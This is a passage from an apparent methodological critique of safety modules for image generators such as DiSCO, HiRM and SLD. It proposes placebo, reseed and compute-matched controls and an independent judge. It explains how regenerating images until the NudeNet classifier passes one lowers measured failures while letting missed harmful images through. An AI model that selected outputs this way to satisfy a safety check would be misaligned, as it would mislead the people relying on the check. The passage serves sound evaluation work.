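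The missing controls are the random-word test on the four protected generators and a second attempt that keeps the original prompt and changes only the seed. If random words cleared 27% of failures on the protected generators, as they did on the plain one, guided search would account for about 25 of the 52.5 points, and the claim that the gains compound would have strong support. If they cleared 45%, the search would account for less than it did on the plain generator.

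The lower failure rate is still useful to an operator, whatever made the second attempt succeed. But an operator with NudeNet in place could simply withhold every flagged image, which would bring the failure rate, as NudeNet measures it, to zero. DiSCO's practical benefit is that some users get an acceptable picture instead of a refusal. Measuring that benefit would require knowing what share of flagged requests end in a safe and relevant image. Relevance matters because the added words sometimes introduce something unrelated, such as the cartoon Minions, that takes over the picture.

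### Controls from research on retries

Research on how AI systems correct their own mistakes has already used this kind of control. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) gave small language models a second chance at programming tasks they had failed, with either the real error messages, only a notice that the program had failed, or a fresh start. The real messages gave no measurable improvement over the bare notice. Starting again worked best for the two smaller models and about as well as the best method for the largest.

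*Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) separates the effect of a new seed from the effect of a written correction in AI models that control robots. When publicly available models retried 684 failed attempts with only a new seed, they succeeded 20.9% of the time. With the same new seed, adding a correction lowered the success rate to 10.8%, and adding a correction with its meaning inverted lowered it to 10.5%. Someone who compared only the first attempt with the corrected one would have concluded that the correction helped.

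Such controls can also provide evidence that the method itself caused the gain. In *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026), telling small language models that their answer was wrong and asking again brought only small and inconsistent gains, so retrying without a hint explained little of the improvement from hints.

### Isolating a module's effect

A placebo for an image safeguard should disturb the generator as much as the real module but contain no information about harm. For HiRM, a researcher could train the text encoder in the same way on a list of furniture instead of nudity. For SLD, the sampler could steer away from a harmless description with the same average force. For DiSCO, the placebo could be a suffix that the search found for a different prompt. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026) uses a similar control. It gives a robot-programming system feedback from a failure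 other than its own, matched by task and, as far as possible, by progress.

In tests of SLD with different unsafe descriptions, steering away from "illegal activity" on violent prompts achieved almost three quarters of the reduction that steering away from violence did. This shows how much a mismatched correction can achieve, although the test only comes close to a placebo comparison because illegal activity overlaps with violence.

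The developer of an add-on should also show that adding it works better than strengthening the existing safeguard. They can test this by running the existing safeguard alone at several strengths, plotting its failure rate against the loss in image quality, and comparing it with the combination at the same loss. Combining SLD with the weakest DUO model for violence fails this test.

Comparing the image quality of two setups requires both ordinary captions and sensitive prompts. As Kil and colleagues note, a safeguard can preserve harmless pictures while ruining those from sensitive prompts.

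A fair test of a module that searches or retries would compare it with a method that uses the same computing time. DiSCO takes about 72 seconds per flagged prompt on Stable Diffusion 1.4, compared with 2.8 seconds for an ordinary image, so the operator could make about 25 new images in the same time. Even if each had a 90% chance of failing, at least one of the 25 would pass 93% of the time. DiSCO's fair comparison is therefore with the much simpler method of making new images until one passes.

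Tests should repeat both training and generation with different seeds. *No Safe Dose* (2026) trained each of two image models five times and generated 10,000 images with each of five seeds per trained copy. The training seed explained 6% of the variation in the rate of unsafe images for one model and 55% for the other. Testing only one trained copy of HiRM or ESD could therefore misrepresent the method, even with many generation seeds.

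Every result also needs a confidence interval, including the contribution a developer claims for a module. Zhang and colleagues report the spread over three runs for DiSCO but give a single figure for each system without it. Some of those figures are very small. RECE's 3.2% on Ring-A-Bell is three failures out of 95, too few to support a precise percentage reduction.

Finally, the judge should have no part in choosing the images. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, argue that when developers use an AI judge to select what a medical system does, the judge becomes part of the treatment, and selection can favour the errors it misses. The simple method of making 25 images and keeping one that NudeNet passes has this weakness, because NudeNet may have missed nudity in the image it passed. DiSCO reduces the risk by searching with human-labelled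 pictures instead of NudeNet, but it never redoes a harmful image that NudeNet missed the first time. Suppose 50 of 100 images are harmful and NudeNet catches 40 of them. If 20 of those 40 pass NudeNet on the second attempt, failures have halved by NudeNet's count, from 40 to 20. An independent judge would find that they had fallen from 50 to 30 at best.
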